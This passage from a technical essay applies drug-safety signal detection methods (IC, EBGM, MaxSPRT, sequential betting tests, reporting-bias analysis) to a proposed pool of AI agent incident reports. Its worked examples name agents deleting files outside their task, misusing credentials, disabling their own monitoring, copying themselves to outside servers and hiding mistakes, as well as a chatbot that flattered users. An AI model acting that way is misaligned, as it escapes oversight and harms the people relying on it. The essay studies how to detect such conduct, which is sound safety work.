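The extended version also looks for combinations of three items. Suling and Pigeot's example is cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that left the market in 2001 because it could cause severe muscle breakdown when patients also took gemfibrozil. The method estimates how many reports would name both drugs and the reaction if only pairwise associations existed, then looks for an excess. For agents, the two drugs could correspond to a model and a tool, or to two models working together. The IC has a similar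 extension. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression* applied it to pairs of drugs, and adding ½ was again enough to stop one or two reports from standing out.

DuMouchel's method can be used outside medicine, and the software package *openEBGM* runs it on any database that records which items occur together. The IC might still be a better starting point for a new pool of agent incidents, because DuMouchel's method has to estimate its five numbers from the data, and a small pool has little data. A single gamma distribution is easier to fit, but it tends to pull every pair towards the same value, including the few that really are different.

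### Testing thousands of pairs

Shrinkage also prevents many of the false signals that come from testing thousands of pairs, and it works best on the rarest pairs. Of 5,000 pairs with an expected count of 0.05, about 240 would have at least one report by chance, but the IC requires at least three for a signal. The probability of that is about 1 in 50,000 per pair, so the analyst can expect about 0.1 false signals from all 5,000.

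Shrinkage helps less as counts grow. A pair with model X's totals needs eight reports for a signal, and has about a 1% chance of getting them if model and behaviour are unrelated. A thousand such unrelated pairs would produce about 10 false signals, compared with about 30 under Evans's thresholds. When the expected count is in the hundreds, half a report makes no practical difference, and about 25 in every thousand unrelated pairs would produce false signals.

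DuMouchel's method goes further because the fitted prior includes an estimate of how common strong associations are. In the invented example, the posterior probability that the true ratio is 1 or less is 28% for model Y and 2% for model X. An analyst can add up these probabilities over a list of candidates to estimate how many have a true ratio of 1 or less. A list of 100 pairs like model X would contain about two, whether the analyst had searched a thousand pairs or a million.

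That estimate holds only if the fitted prior is about right, and it measures reports rather than behaviour. If a researcher posts 75 demonstrations of one trick, the excess of reports is real, so shrinkage will barely reduce it.

### How the methods perform on drug data

To compare methods, researchers need a *reference set*, a list of drug–reaction pairs that they already believe to be real or not. *Sensitivity* is the share of real pairs that a method flags, and *specificity* is the share of the other pairs that it does not flag. *Precision* is the share of flagged pairs that are real.

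*Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2026) used FDA reports from 2015 to 2019 on 69 newly approved drugs. It counted a drug-reaction pair as real if the drug's US label added the reaction between 2016 and 2019, and it credited a method only for signals raised before the label changed. This is a fair test of early warning, because publicity after a label change can generate reports. The IC found 50.1% of the reactions, but its precision was only 16.1%.

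The true precision was probably higher, because the comparison group could include reactions that were already on a drug's label before the study began. Some signals counted as false were therefore correct but already known.

In *Adverse drug reaction signal detection via the long short-term memory model*, Cao, Chi and colleagues (2025) compared four standard methods on reports from Guangdong province, China. Experts had confirmed 448 cases through on-site investigations.

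| Reference set | Method and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haguinet and colleagues | IC025 above 0 | 50.1% | 74.9% |
| Cao and colleagues | PRR, lower bound above 1 | 68.5% | 58.5% |
| Cao and colleagues | ROR, lower bound above 1 | 68.5% | 58.6% |
| Cao and colleagues | IC, lower bound above 0 | 73.8% | 60.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | EB05 above 2 | 44.9% | 84.8% |

The IC performs slightly better than the PRR and ROR on both measures in Guangdong. EB05 has a stricter threshold, so, as expected, it gives far fewer false alarms but misses more than half of the real cases. The specificity figures are not very reliable, because Cao and colleagues used these same four methods to choose the 1,928 negative cases. They also report a sensitivity of 95% for a neural network that processed the whole report, but its input included officials' own evaluations of each case,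 which the other methods did not use.

Larger comparisons have not found a clearly superior method. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* summarises one that covered databases held by national agencies, international organisations and drug companies. No algorithm was consistently best, gains in sensitivity often reduced precision, and precision fell as drugs grew older. A European research consortium called PROTECT concluded that, for a given threshold, an organisation can choose its statistic mainly for convenience. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, the threshold determines how early signals arrive, how many there are and how much work they create.

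So the operators of an agent pool don't need to deliberate long between the IC and the EBGM. They could pick the IC, because anyone can check it by hand, and use the time saved to work out how many false alarms they can investigate.

It is harder to establish whether these methods would have caught problems sooner than people did. In one FDA example, a heart defibrillator had wires that fractured. Analysts who went back over the old reports found that data mining could have raised a signal in March 2006, ten months before traditional methods did, but they already knew which device to look at. The 2010–11 flu vaccine Fluzone is a more convincing case. Using a threshold fixed in advance, the FDA's shrinkage method detected an excess of fever-related seizures in young children on its own.

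### Borrowing from similar behaviours

The IC performs worst on pairs with few reports, which are the pairs an agent pool would most need it for. Haguinet and colleagues found that its sensitivity was only 10.9% for pairs with three or fewer reports.

The method changes what the estimate shrinks towards. The ordinary IC pulls every sparse pair towards 0. If a drug has one report of swollen eyelids and many of swelling around the eyes, it makes more sense to pull the first reaction's IC towards the second's. The method scores how similar two reactions are by their positions in medical dictionaries. It then averages the ICs of the same drug's similar reactions, giving more weight to those that are closer in meaning and have more data, and centres a new prior on this average.

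Because the neighbours may be misleading, the method mixes the prior borrowed from them with a vague prior centred on 0. The borrowed prior gets more weight the closer the best match is in meaning.

| | Ordinary IC | IC with borrowing | IC with borrowing, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50.1% | 57.0% | 51.4% |
| Precision | 16.1% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Specificity | 74.9% | 67.6% | 74.8% |

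At the usual threshold, borrowing finds more real reactions but also produces more false alarms. The stricter version has slightly better sensitivity and precision than the ordinary IC, and about the same specificity. Among pairs with three or fewer reports, borrowing at the usual threshold raised sensitivity from 10.9% to 26.0% and slightly increased precision.

Borrowing also detected signals more than five months earlier on average. That figure is partly an artefact, because when only one method found a reaction, the researchers treated the other as having found it in early 2020. When both methods had about the same precision, borrowing still detected signals a little over a month earlier.

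An agent pool could do the same with a shared dictionary of behaviours. One report of a model deleting a folder outside its task would count for more if there were also many reports of the same model overwriting files outside its task. Someone would first have to decide which behaviours are similar, and on what grounds. Deleting the wrong folder and deleting a log to hide a mistake are both unrequested deletions, but a model prone to one may not be prone to the other.

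### The first report of a grave behaviour

*Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine* (2026) lists delayed signals among the drawbacks of Bayesian methods. The IC cannot produce a signal from fewer than three reports. If reports of a behaviour reach the pool once every two months on average, the third arrives after about six months. Developers may have replaced the model by then, in which case the signal never comes.

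A four-month delay is tolerable for misplaced folders, but it would be much less tolerable if the agent had switched off its own monitoring or copied itself to an outside server. The IC is calculated the same way for both kinds of behaviour, because its formula uses only two counts and no information about what the agent did.

Lowering the threshold for every pair would be a poor remedy because it would bring back the 240 single-report pairs. Drug agencies instead treat certain reactions separately. Cutroneo and colleagues describe *designated medical events*, which are rare, serious and strongly linked to drugs. One example is torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance. European regulators keep a list of these events and review individual reports of them whatever the statistics show.

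Events on that list should be serious and seldom have an ordinary explanation. Heart attacks are serious, but they are so common that one in a patient taking a new drug is only weak evidence that the drug caused it. Torsade de pointes is rare and drugs often cause it, so even a single case suggests that the drug is responsible. By the same reasoning, disabling monitoring would belong on the list, because few users ask an agent to do that and it seldom happens by accident. The loss of a production database is serious but has many ordinary explanations, such as a user typing the wrong instruction, so a report of such a loss would need some sign that the agent had acted outside its task.

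The work would be manageable if the list stayed short. If 1 in 200 of the pool's 20,000 reports concerned a listed behaviour and each took a day to review (the rate and the review time are invented), one person could review them all in about five months. Putting every serious incident on the list could easily make that twenty times longer.

A reviewer of a single report can use evidence that is missing from the counts. For drugs, Cutroneo and colleagues stress the written narrative, which may describe the patient's medical history, the timing of the reaction and the tests doctors ran. An agent's logs may show even more, such as whether the agent found the monitoring switch by accident or went looking for it.

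The pool's members should agree on the list before the reports arrive. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* recommends that organisations specify their decision process in advance as far as possible, and document it in every case. Without an agreed list, the developer named in the first report would have every reason to argue that one case proves nothing, and could cite the IC as support.

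## Incident rates and repeated testing when usage is known

The PRR and the IC both estimate the expected count from other reports. If organisations also share their *exposure*, meaning how much they used each model, analysts can calculate the expected count from usage.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that coding agents have in the past used credentials nobody gave them about once in 100,000 sessions. A new model has run 300,000 sessions, so at the past rate the pool would receive about three such incidents. It receives nine, which is a rate of 3 per 100,000 sessions, with an exact 95% interval of 1.4 to 5.7.

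Unlike the ratios, a rate doesn't rise when a developer fixes a model's other faults, and it can reveal a fault that all models share. But it still covers only reported incidents. If the baseline of one in 100,000 came from a developer's complete logs and pool members report one incident in three, nine real incidents would produce three reports, the number expected at the baseline rate.

### Sessions, tool calls or hours

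Exposure can mean the number of sessions, the hours an agent worked on its own, or the number of tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message). The choice can reverse a comparison, as with these two invented agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 4 | 20 |
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours of autonomous work | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Tool calls | 1 million | 10 million |
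| Incidents per 100,000 sessions | 4 | 20 |
| Incidents per 1,000 hours | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Incidents per million tool calls | 4 | 2 |

Agent B has five times as many incidents as agent A per session, the same number per hour and half as many per tool call. Its jobs are longer and have more steps, so each session has more chances for something to go wrong.

Counting tool calls comes closest to counting those chances, but most calls could do little damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. An agent that reads a thousand files before it deletes the wrong one will look very safe per call. For wrongful deletions, a better denominator would be the agent's total number of deletions. Hourly rates make a faster model look worse because it finishes the same work in less time.

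No single party holds all these figures for every agent. When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's public interface, Anthropic sees individual tool calls but can't reliably link them into sessions, and it often can't tell whether a call belongs to real work or a test. A random sample of calls also over-represents agents that take many steps. For its own coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic can follow and time whole sessions. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand took over 45 minutes. A later Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people.

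The organisation that runs the agent is often better placed to measure usage. According to Anthropic's documentation, a company can export its own Claude Code session counts, tool results and active time, with separate figures for the user's time and the agent's. A company like Uber, which divides its work among tools from several developers, is also the only party that can add up all of its own use. But the Claude Code session counter also goes up when someone resumes an old session or opens the agent dashboard, and settings on employees' computers don't apply to cloud sessions, so two companies could do the same work and report quite different totals.

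Sessions seem the most practical common denominator, provided the pool defines when a session begins. If some members can also report the number of tool calls or hours, analysts could check whether an excess of incidents is due only to longer jobs.

### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

The people running a pool would want to compare incidents with usage every week to catch problems early. But a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance each time they run it. These chances accumulate, though they don't simply add up, because successive checks share most of their data. For an ordinary two-sided test on normally distributed data, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 19%, fifty raise it to about 32%, and unlimited checks make a false alarm certain eventually.

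Vaccine safety researchers met this problem when the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the American public health agency CDC, began analysing health records weekly. They solved it with the *maximised sequential probability ratio test* (MaxSPRT), which *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) describes and extends.

### How MaxSPRT works

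An older sequential test required the analyst to name a particular excess in advance, such as a doubled rate, and was very sensitive to that choice. MaxSPRT instead uses whichever rate above the baseline fits the data best, and asks how much better it fits than the baseline does. If the count of incidents follows a Poisson distribution, the best-fitting rate is *O*/*E* times the baseline. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

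LLR = (*E* − *O*) + *O* ln(*O*/*E*)

when *O* is greater than *E*, and 0 otherwise.

With nine incidents and three expected at the baseline rate, the log-likelihood ratio is (3 − 9) + 9 × ln 3 = −6 + 9.89 = 3.89. Nine incidents are therefore e^3.89, or about 49, times as probable at a rate of 3 per 100,000 sessions as at the baseline rate of 1 per 100,000.

The analyst recalculates the score as data arrive and declares a signal if it ever reaches a *critical value*. One could find this value by simulating the whole monitoring period many times for a model with no excess risk and recording the highest score each time. Only 5% of these highest scores would reach the critical value, so the 5% risk of a false alarm covers all the checks combined. The score is more likely to reach any given value by chance over a longer period, so the critical value rises with the planned length of monitoring,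 which Kulldorff and Silva measure in expected events.

| Expected incidents by the planned end | Sessions, at one incident per 100,000 | Critical value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300,000 | 3.16 |
| 20 | 2 million | 3.63 |
| 60 | 6 million | 3.86 |
| 80 | 8 million | 3.91 |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 4.32 |

A score of 3.89 is a signal if the pool planned to monitor up to six million sessions, but falls just below the threshold if it planned to monitor up to eight million. One more incident without further sessions would raise the score to 5.0, which is a signal under either plan. The pool has to set the maximum number of sessions in advance, because an analyst who chose it after seeing the score could pick whichever limit gave the result they wanted.

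In its basic form, the test can produce a signal from a single incident. With two million planned sessions, one incident in the first 980 would be enough. Kulldorff and Silva studied the effect of requiring a minimum number of incidents before the test can signal. This rule prevents the earliest false alarms, so analysts can lower the critical value while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm within 5%. Requiring at least three incidents lowers the critical value for eight million sessions from 3.91 to 3.66, which is low enough for the nine incidents to produce a signal.

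Such a minimum can also speed up detection. For a true doubling of the rate and two million planned sessions, requiring three events raises the chance of a signal from 92.1% to 93.6% and shortens the average wait from 696,000 sessions to 662,000. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six. These are their results for a minimum of three, converted into sessions:

| True rate compared with the baseline | Chance of a signal within 2 million sessions | Average sessions before the signal |
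|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 49% | 865,000 |
| 2 times | 94% | 662,000 |
| 3 times | Nearly 100% | 253,000 |
| 10 times | Nearly 100% | 33,000 |

At 200,000 sessions a day, Uber would detect a tripled incident rate in just over a day if one model ran all the sessions. For a behaviour with a baseline rate of one in a million, every session count in the table would be ten times larger, and most organisations would need the pooled data.

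Kulldorff and Silva point out that extending vaccine surveillance by months or years is cheap. But an AI agent's developer may replace the model before the pool contains enough sessions to detect a moderate excess of incidents.

### When the baseline is wrong

The Poisson version of MaxSPRT assumes the baseline rate is known exactly. Suppose the baseline of one per 100,000 came from ten incidents in a million sessions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.48 to 1.84 per 100,000. At the top of that range, the expected count in the pool would be 5.5 incidents rather than three, and the score for nine observed incidents would drop from 3.89 to 0.9.

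Bursts of incidents also inflate the score. If each fault produces three incidents at once, nine incidents amount to three separate events where one was expected, and the score falls to 1.3. Session counts may also reach the pool daily while incident reports take weeks, which makes a new model look safer than it is. Vaccine analysts avoid this problem by counting an injection only after its risk period has passed. A pool could likewise leave out sessions from the last few weeks.

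An unfair comparison can do more harm than repeated testing. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, used American health records on the 2009–10 swine flu vaccine. They picked 93 *negative controls*, outcomes the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe. Any signal for one of these was therefore a false alarm. They checked the data monthly for nine months in two ways. One compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year, adjusting for age and sex. The other compared the weeks after each person's vaccination with other times in the same person's life.

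| False alarm rate | Compared with the previous year | Compared with the same people at other times |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| MaxSPRT and calibration | 5.4% | 4.3% |

*Calibration* means using the negative controls to estimate how far off the method is when there is no effect, then raising the critical value to allow for it. In the first column, calibration helped more than MaxSPRT did. With 93 outcomes, one false alarm changes the rate by about one percentage point, so the small differences in the second column mean little. In simulations with biased data, however, calibration often caused the test to miss more real effects.

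Agent pools could copy both ideas. They could compare the same organisation doing the same kind of work before and after it switched models. As a negative control, they could use an event that the model cannot cause, such as a session lost to a network outage. If reports of these events also rise after the switch, members have probably started reporting more of everything.

### Testing many groups as reports arrive

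MaxSPRT corrects for repeated checks but not for testing many pairs. Applying it to 1,000 pairs with no excess risk could produce up to 50 false signals on average. Dai and colleagues' method corrects for both. It checks whether a group is more common among reports than among users.

The method relies on the usage shares and the limit on over-reporting described earlier. In its simplest form, it also assumes that reports arrive independently and that the mix of people reporting stays the same, although the paper explains how to relax these assumptions.

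The analyst chooses a factor, *β*, and tests whether a group's share of the reports exceeds *β* times its share of use. In one version of the test, an imaginary gambler for each group starts with $1 and bets that each new report will come from that group, at odds that are fair if the group's share of reports is exactly *β* times its share of use. If the true share is no higher than that, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1 in 100. This limit holds however often the analyst checks, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance how long to monitor.

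In the earlier example, agents with command-line access account for 20% of sessions and 50% of incident reports. With *β* at 1.25, the gambler bets against a share of 25%. A simple bet multiplies the money by 1.75 when a report comes from this group and by 0.75 when it doesn't. The multiplier averages exactly 1 if the true share is 25%, while at 50% the money grows by about 15% per report.

To keep the chance of any false alarm at 10% across ten groups, the analyst allows each group a 1% chance, so the gambler must reach $100, which takes about 34 reports. With a hundred groups, the target rises to $1,000, which takes only about 17 more reports. Under the same limit of 1.25 on over-reporting, a signal means these agents' true risk is above average. The real method also adjusts the size of the bet after each report.

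Dai and colleagues tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set *β* at 2, and ran the betting test on the reports in their original order. The test flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12–17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, around the time regulators first authorised a vaccine for children under 16. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. However, the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis, which a real monitoring team would have had to suspect first. They also lacked vaccination figures for each combination of age and sex, so they estimated them by multiplying the share for each age group by the share for each sex.

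In their second test, the harm was real but they had to simulate the reports. They used 2019 mortgage data on 183,000 applicants at three large lenders, split into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was a refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. They simulated three patterns of reporting, from one where financially healthy applicants reported most often to one where they reported least. These are averages for the betting test over 100 random orderings:

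| Who reports most | *β* = 1.2: reports needed | True risk of the first group flagged | *β* = 1.8: reports needed | True risk of the first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially healthy applicants | 638 | 1.70 times average | 16,425 | 1.98 times average |
| Everyone refused, equally | 519 | 1.65 times average | 9,977 | 1.89 times average |
| Financially struggling applicants | 403 | 1.65 times average | 4,629 | 1.76 times average |

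Misleading reports triggered the alarm sooner, but the flagged groups had suffered somewhat less harm. A quicker test, whose guarantee against false alarms is only approximate, did worse. In one setting it stopped after 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had on average only 1.05 times the average risk. Raising *β* required up to 26 times as many reports, so Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low value and retesting at higher ones.

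If two groups have the same relative excess of incidents, the test detects it first in the larger group. A dangerous combination of model and tools that few organisations use would therefore be among the last detected.

Most AI systems have no public channel that could supply such reports. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) knew of no channel in mainstream use that collects individual reports about one AI system and adds them up over time. Social media can serve as an informal channel, but only for problems that people find worth posting about. In April 2025, after about a week of complaints there, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users and endorsed their delusions.

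### What self-driving cars show about news-based counts

Self-driving cars in California are a rare case where public incident data can be checked against better records. Companies that test the cars on the state's roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these records with 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports.

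They borrowed three corrections from epidemic monitoring. Because incidents entered the database an average of 170 days late, they estimated how many recent ones were still missing. They divided incidents by miles driven to account for growing use. They also considered whether media attention had inflated the counts. For cars, they judged the spikes in coverage too brief to matter, but in a second study, on deepfakes, they adjusted for Google searches.

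They then assigned each month to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", based on the level and trend of incidents. They did this separately for the news-based data and the mandatory reports, and the two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's *kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. The monthly counts were weakly correlated, at 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting didn't raise the correlation much.

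Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while the state received at least one collision report in every month, so the two could have agreed in at most 46%. The mileage figures also cover only December 2020 to November 2024, so the phases for other months are based on raw counts. (The paper gives the period of comparison as 85 months, but its dates span 74.) Even so, anyone who relied on the news-based database would have missed three of the five shifts in the pattern of collisions that were plain in the mandatory reports.

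Accounting for mileage also changed the apparent trend, because the number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing use, not growing danger, drove the counts. The data only weakly support a real fall in the rate, since a slope at least that far from zero would arise by chance about 27% of the time even if the true rate were constant. Abraham and colleagues also found that the variance of the incident data was 12 to 14 times its mean in both studies. Poisson-based MaxSPRT assumes the two are equal, so it would give far too many false alarms on data like these.

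Abraham and colleagues conclude that the statistics should support expert judgement, not replace it. To demonstrate this, they read the incident reports, leaving out Teslas because they had human supervisors. They identified Waymo's arrival in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. Two of these dates matched important changes in the state's data. This is weak evidence for expert panels, because the researchers already had the state's data and nobody tested independent experts. The events they identified also show how deployment changed, not how risk per mile changed. Still, an expert who knows that a company has just given its agents access to production systems can explain a jump in incidents that no formula could explain.

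Members of an agent incident pool could report their own session counts and minor events that no journalist would cover. This would make the pool's data more complete than the news-based database and closer to California's mandatory records.

### When to decline to name a trend

The usage figures will often be incomplete. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to describe trends in that case, including a rule for when to give no answer.

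The analyst starts with a question that always specifies the subjects, their exposure, the harmful event and the period. For agents, it might be "Among sessions in which an agent could delete files, how many per quarter ended with a deletion outside the task?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using direct measurement where possible, then a combination of indirect sources, then expert estimates. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains.

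Otherwise the two trends determine the label:

| | Exposure falling | Exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Concentrating | Escalating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Receding | Mitigating |

The analyst also gives an uncertainty range for each of the four estimates. A computer repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and counts how often each label results. A draw counts as "Unclassifiable" if either trend changes by less than about 5%.

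Mengesha and colleagues applied this to American conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that the number of these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with these failures therefore fell from 60% to 33%. The result was "Mitigating" in 58.6% of draws, "Unclassifiable" in 31.6% and "Escalating" in 9.8%.

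The label "Mitigating" is easy to misread, because the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the label does not describe the absolute scale of harm. The fall in the share also depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues applied those results to every other chatbot.

Incident databases could provide little more than a minimum count. In one, the number of matching cases rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, mostly because two entries each summarised a broad problem instead of describing one event. In another, the researchers removed duplicates and summaries and found that the count rose from one to four.

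The method could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts go unreported, so there is no good measure of exposure. The method also compares only two periods, so it would miss a sudden rise that reversed within one of them.

Comparing periods cancels out a constant reporting bias. If members report one incident in ten in both quarters, the trend in the rate is still correct, but it will be wrong if reporting improves between the two.

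For rare behaviours, it will often be right not to report a trend, even with perfect usage data. Suppose a pool records two incidents in a million sessions in one quarter and five in three million the next. The rate appears to have fallen from 2 to 1.7 per million, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a sevenfold fall to a nearly ninefold rise. The members would need to record more incidents before they could identify a trend, so they would have to wait or recruit more organisations.

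## Reporting biases and what they do to the statistics

Recruiting more organisations gives a pool more reports, but people still decide which incidents to report. Confidence intervals and shrinkage account for chance, not for people being unusually likely or unlikely to report a particular group of incidents. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with examples from the World Health Organization's database, which held 39.9 million reports, excluding suspected duplicates. Some drugs had strong signals for reactions they do not cause, while real problems with other drugs stayed hidden for years.

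### Most incidents go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had searched intensively for drug reactions in a group of patients, so it was possible to work out how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Serious reactions were reported only slightly more often, with a median of 85% unreported in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs. Over six years, doctors in Canada reported 4% of the country's 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

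Incidents often go unreported because nobody notices them. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, a survey of health professionals, 43 of the 55 who had never reported a reaction said they would have done so if they had recognised one. A user who approves 50 agent actions in a session probably also misses incidents that they would have reported.

Heavy under-reporting distorts the reporting odds ratio less than one might expect. Suppose the chance that a user reports an incident is one factor that depends on the model multiplied by another that depends on the behaviour. In an invented example, users of model A are four times as likely to report an incident as users of model B, and users of either model are five times as likely to report credential misuse as a wrong deletion.

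| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Credential misuse: incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a report | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% |
| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong deletion: incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of a report | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% |
| Reports | 80 | 40 |

Only 170 of the 3,200 incidents reach the pool, so 95% go unreported. But the odds ratio is the same for the incidents, (100/1,000) / (100/2,000) = 2, and the reports, (40/80) / (10/40) = 2. The four reporting factors cancel because each appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator of *ad*/*bc*.

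The PRR is less robust than the ROR. It falls from 1.91 for the incidents to 1.67 for the reports, because the behaviour factors do not cancel completely in a ratio of shares. In a real pool, they cancel only approximately for the ROR too, because "any other behaviour" is a mixture that differs from model to model.

Even when underreporting does not bias the estimate, it makes the estimate less certain. If all 3,200 incidents were reported, the 95% interval for the reporting odds ratio (ROR) would run from 1.5 to 2.7. With 170 reports, it runs from 0.9 to 4.4, which includes 1, so there is no longer a signal.

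The cancellation fails if something changes the chance of a report for only one pair of model and behaviour. Suppose people are twice as likely to notice credential misuse by model A, and nothing else changes. Model A then has 80 credential reports instead of 40, and its ROR doubles to 4. If the two models had been identical, the ROR would have been 2 instead of 1.

### Publicity and warnings

Up to 1998, the World Health Organization's database had one report of autism after the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, with 0.03 expected. The count jumped to 42 in 1999, with 0.4 expected, after a fraudulent and now retracted paper claimed a link. Even after shrinkage, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 47. Fusaroli and colleagues note that other vaccines then began to show an excess of autism reports, though none of them causes autism.

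Official warnings may have less influence on reporting. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) studied 100 drugs that had FDA alerts. As a control, they used sham alerts dated five quarters before the real ones, then compared reports in the two quarters before each alert with those in the two quarters after it. Among the 43 drugs with enough data, reports rose by at least half after 7 of the real alerts and 7 of the sham ones. Reports of the specific reactions named in the alerts rose that much after 10 of 61 real alerts and 14 of the sham ones.

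That is good evidence that most alerts don't cause a surge in reports, but the study could easily have missed the worst cases. It included only drug–reaction pairs with at least five reports in the quarter before the alert, so a pair like MMR and autism, with only one report ever, would not have qualified. It also left out the quarter in which the alert appeared. Most of the researchers worked for a company that mined FDA reports, so they had an interest in showing that the data were sound. They also list earlier studies that found surges, including an Italian one in which three of four regulatory warnings led to more reports.

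Agent incidents attract publicity, and after a story like the Hugging Face intrusion, many companies will search their logs for something similar. The effect on the PRR depends on whether they look for incidents involving the same model or for the same behaviour in any model. If a news story about model X triples its credential misuse reports from nine to 27, its PRR rises from 3.35 to 9.9. If the story makes users of every model report credential misuse three times as often, the PRR barely changes, to 3.3.

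Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news articles contain too many sudden, dramatic events covered in English and too few slow or widely spread harms.

Fusaroli and colleagues suggest plotting the ratio over time alongside the dates of warnings and lawsuits. An agent pool could also recalculate it using only reports that arrived before the story. But there may be very few of those, and this would discard real incidents that people had overlooked until the publicity. It might be better for members to search their old logs for the behaviour, using the same rule for every model. The publicity would then affect all models alike and mostly cancel out, but only members that had kept their logs could take part.

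### The disputed early peak

In 1984 Weber examined British reports of adverse reactions to seven anti-inflammatory painkillers and concluded that the number of reports about a drug rises until the end of its second year on the market, then declines. The usual explanation of this *Weber effect* is that doctors gradually stop reporting mild reactions.

Most recent studies have not found the Weber effect. Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, followed 15 drugs used in cancer care for five years after approval. Reports on two of the drugs peaked in the second year but did not then decline steadily, and reports on four rose every year. According to Arora and colleagues, the 62 drugs in Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, did not support the pattern either. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a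 European study of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, found it in one of them.

A two-year cycle would hardly matter for agents, because few models stay in use that long. But users might well lose interest in a new model's minor faults within weeks. If they reported less of everything, the change would act as a model factor and cancel. If they stopped reporting trivial faults but kept reporting serious ones, serious behaviours would make up a growing share of the model's reports, and its ratios would rise as they did when model X's developer fixed half of its other faults. Analysts could compare models at the same number of weeks after release, but a small pool would often have too few models to compare.

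### Masking

Suppose a faulty login tool causes 500 extra reports of credential misuse by one other model. The other models now have 551 credential reports out of 19,500, or 2.8%. Model X's PRR falls from 3.35 to 0.32, and its expected count rises from 3 to 27. Model X now looks unusually safe, although its behaviour hasn't changed and it still has nine reports.

In Fusaroli and colleagues' data, the many reports linking statins to rhabdomyolysis (severe muscle breakdown) delayed a real signal for another drug by about seven years, which would be too long for any pool of AI agent incidents. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of all reports of it. The antidepressant venlafaxine did not show a signal for rhabdomyolysis until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the reports linking statins to the reaction, venlafaxine's signal was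 already visible in 2003.

Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, uncovered 974 signals in the EU's database by removing the product with the strongest masking effect. They still concluded that significant masking is rare in large databases and mostly affects events with few reports. That conclusion is not very reassuring for an agent pool, which would be small and used mainly to find events with few reports.

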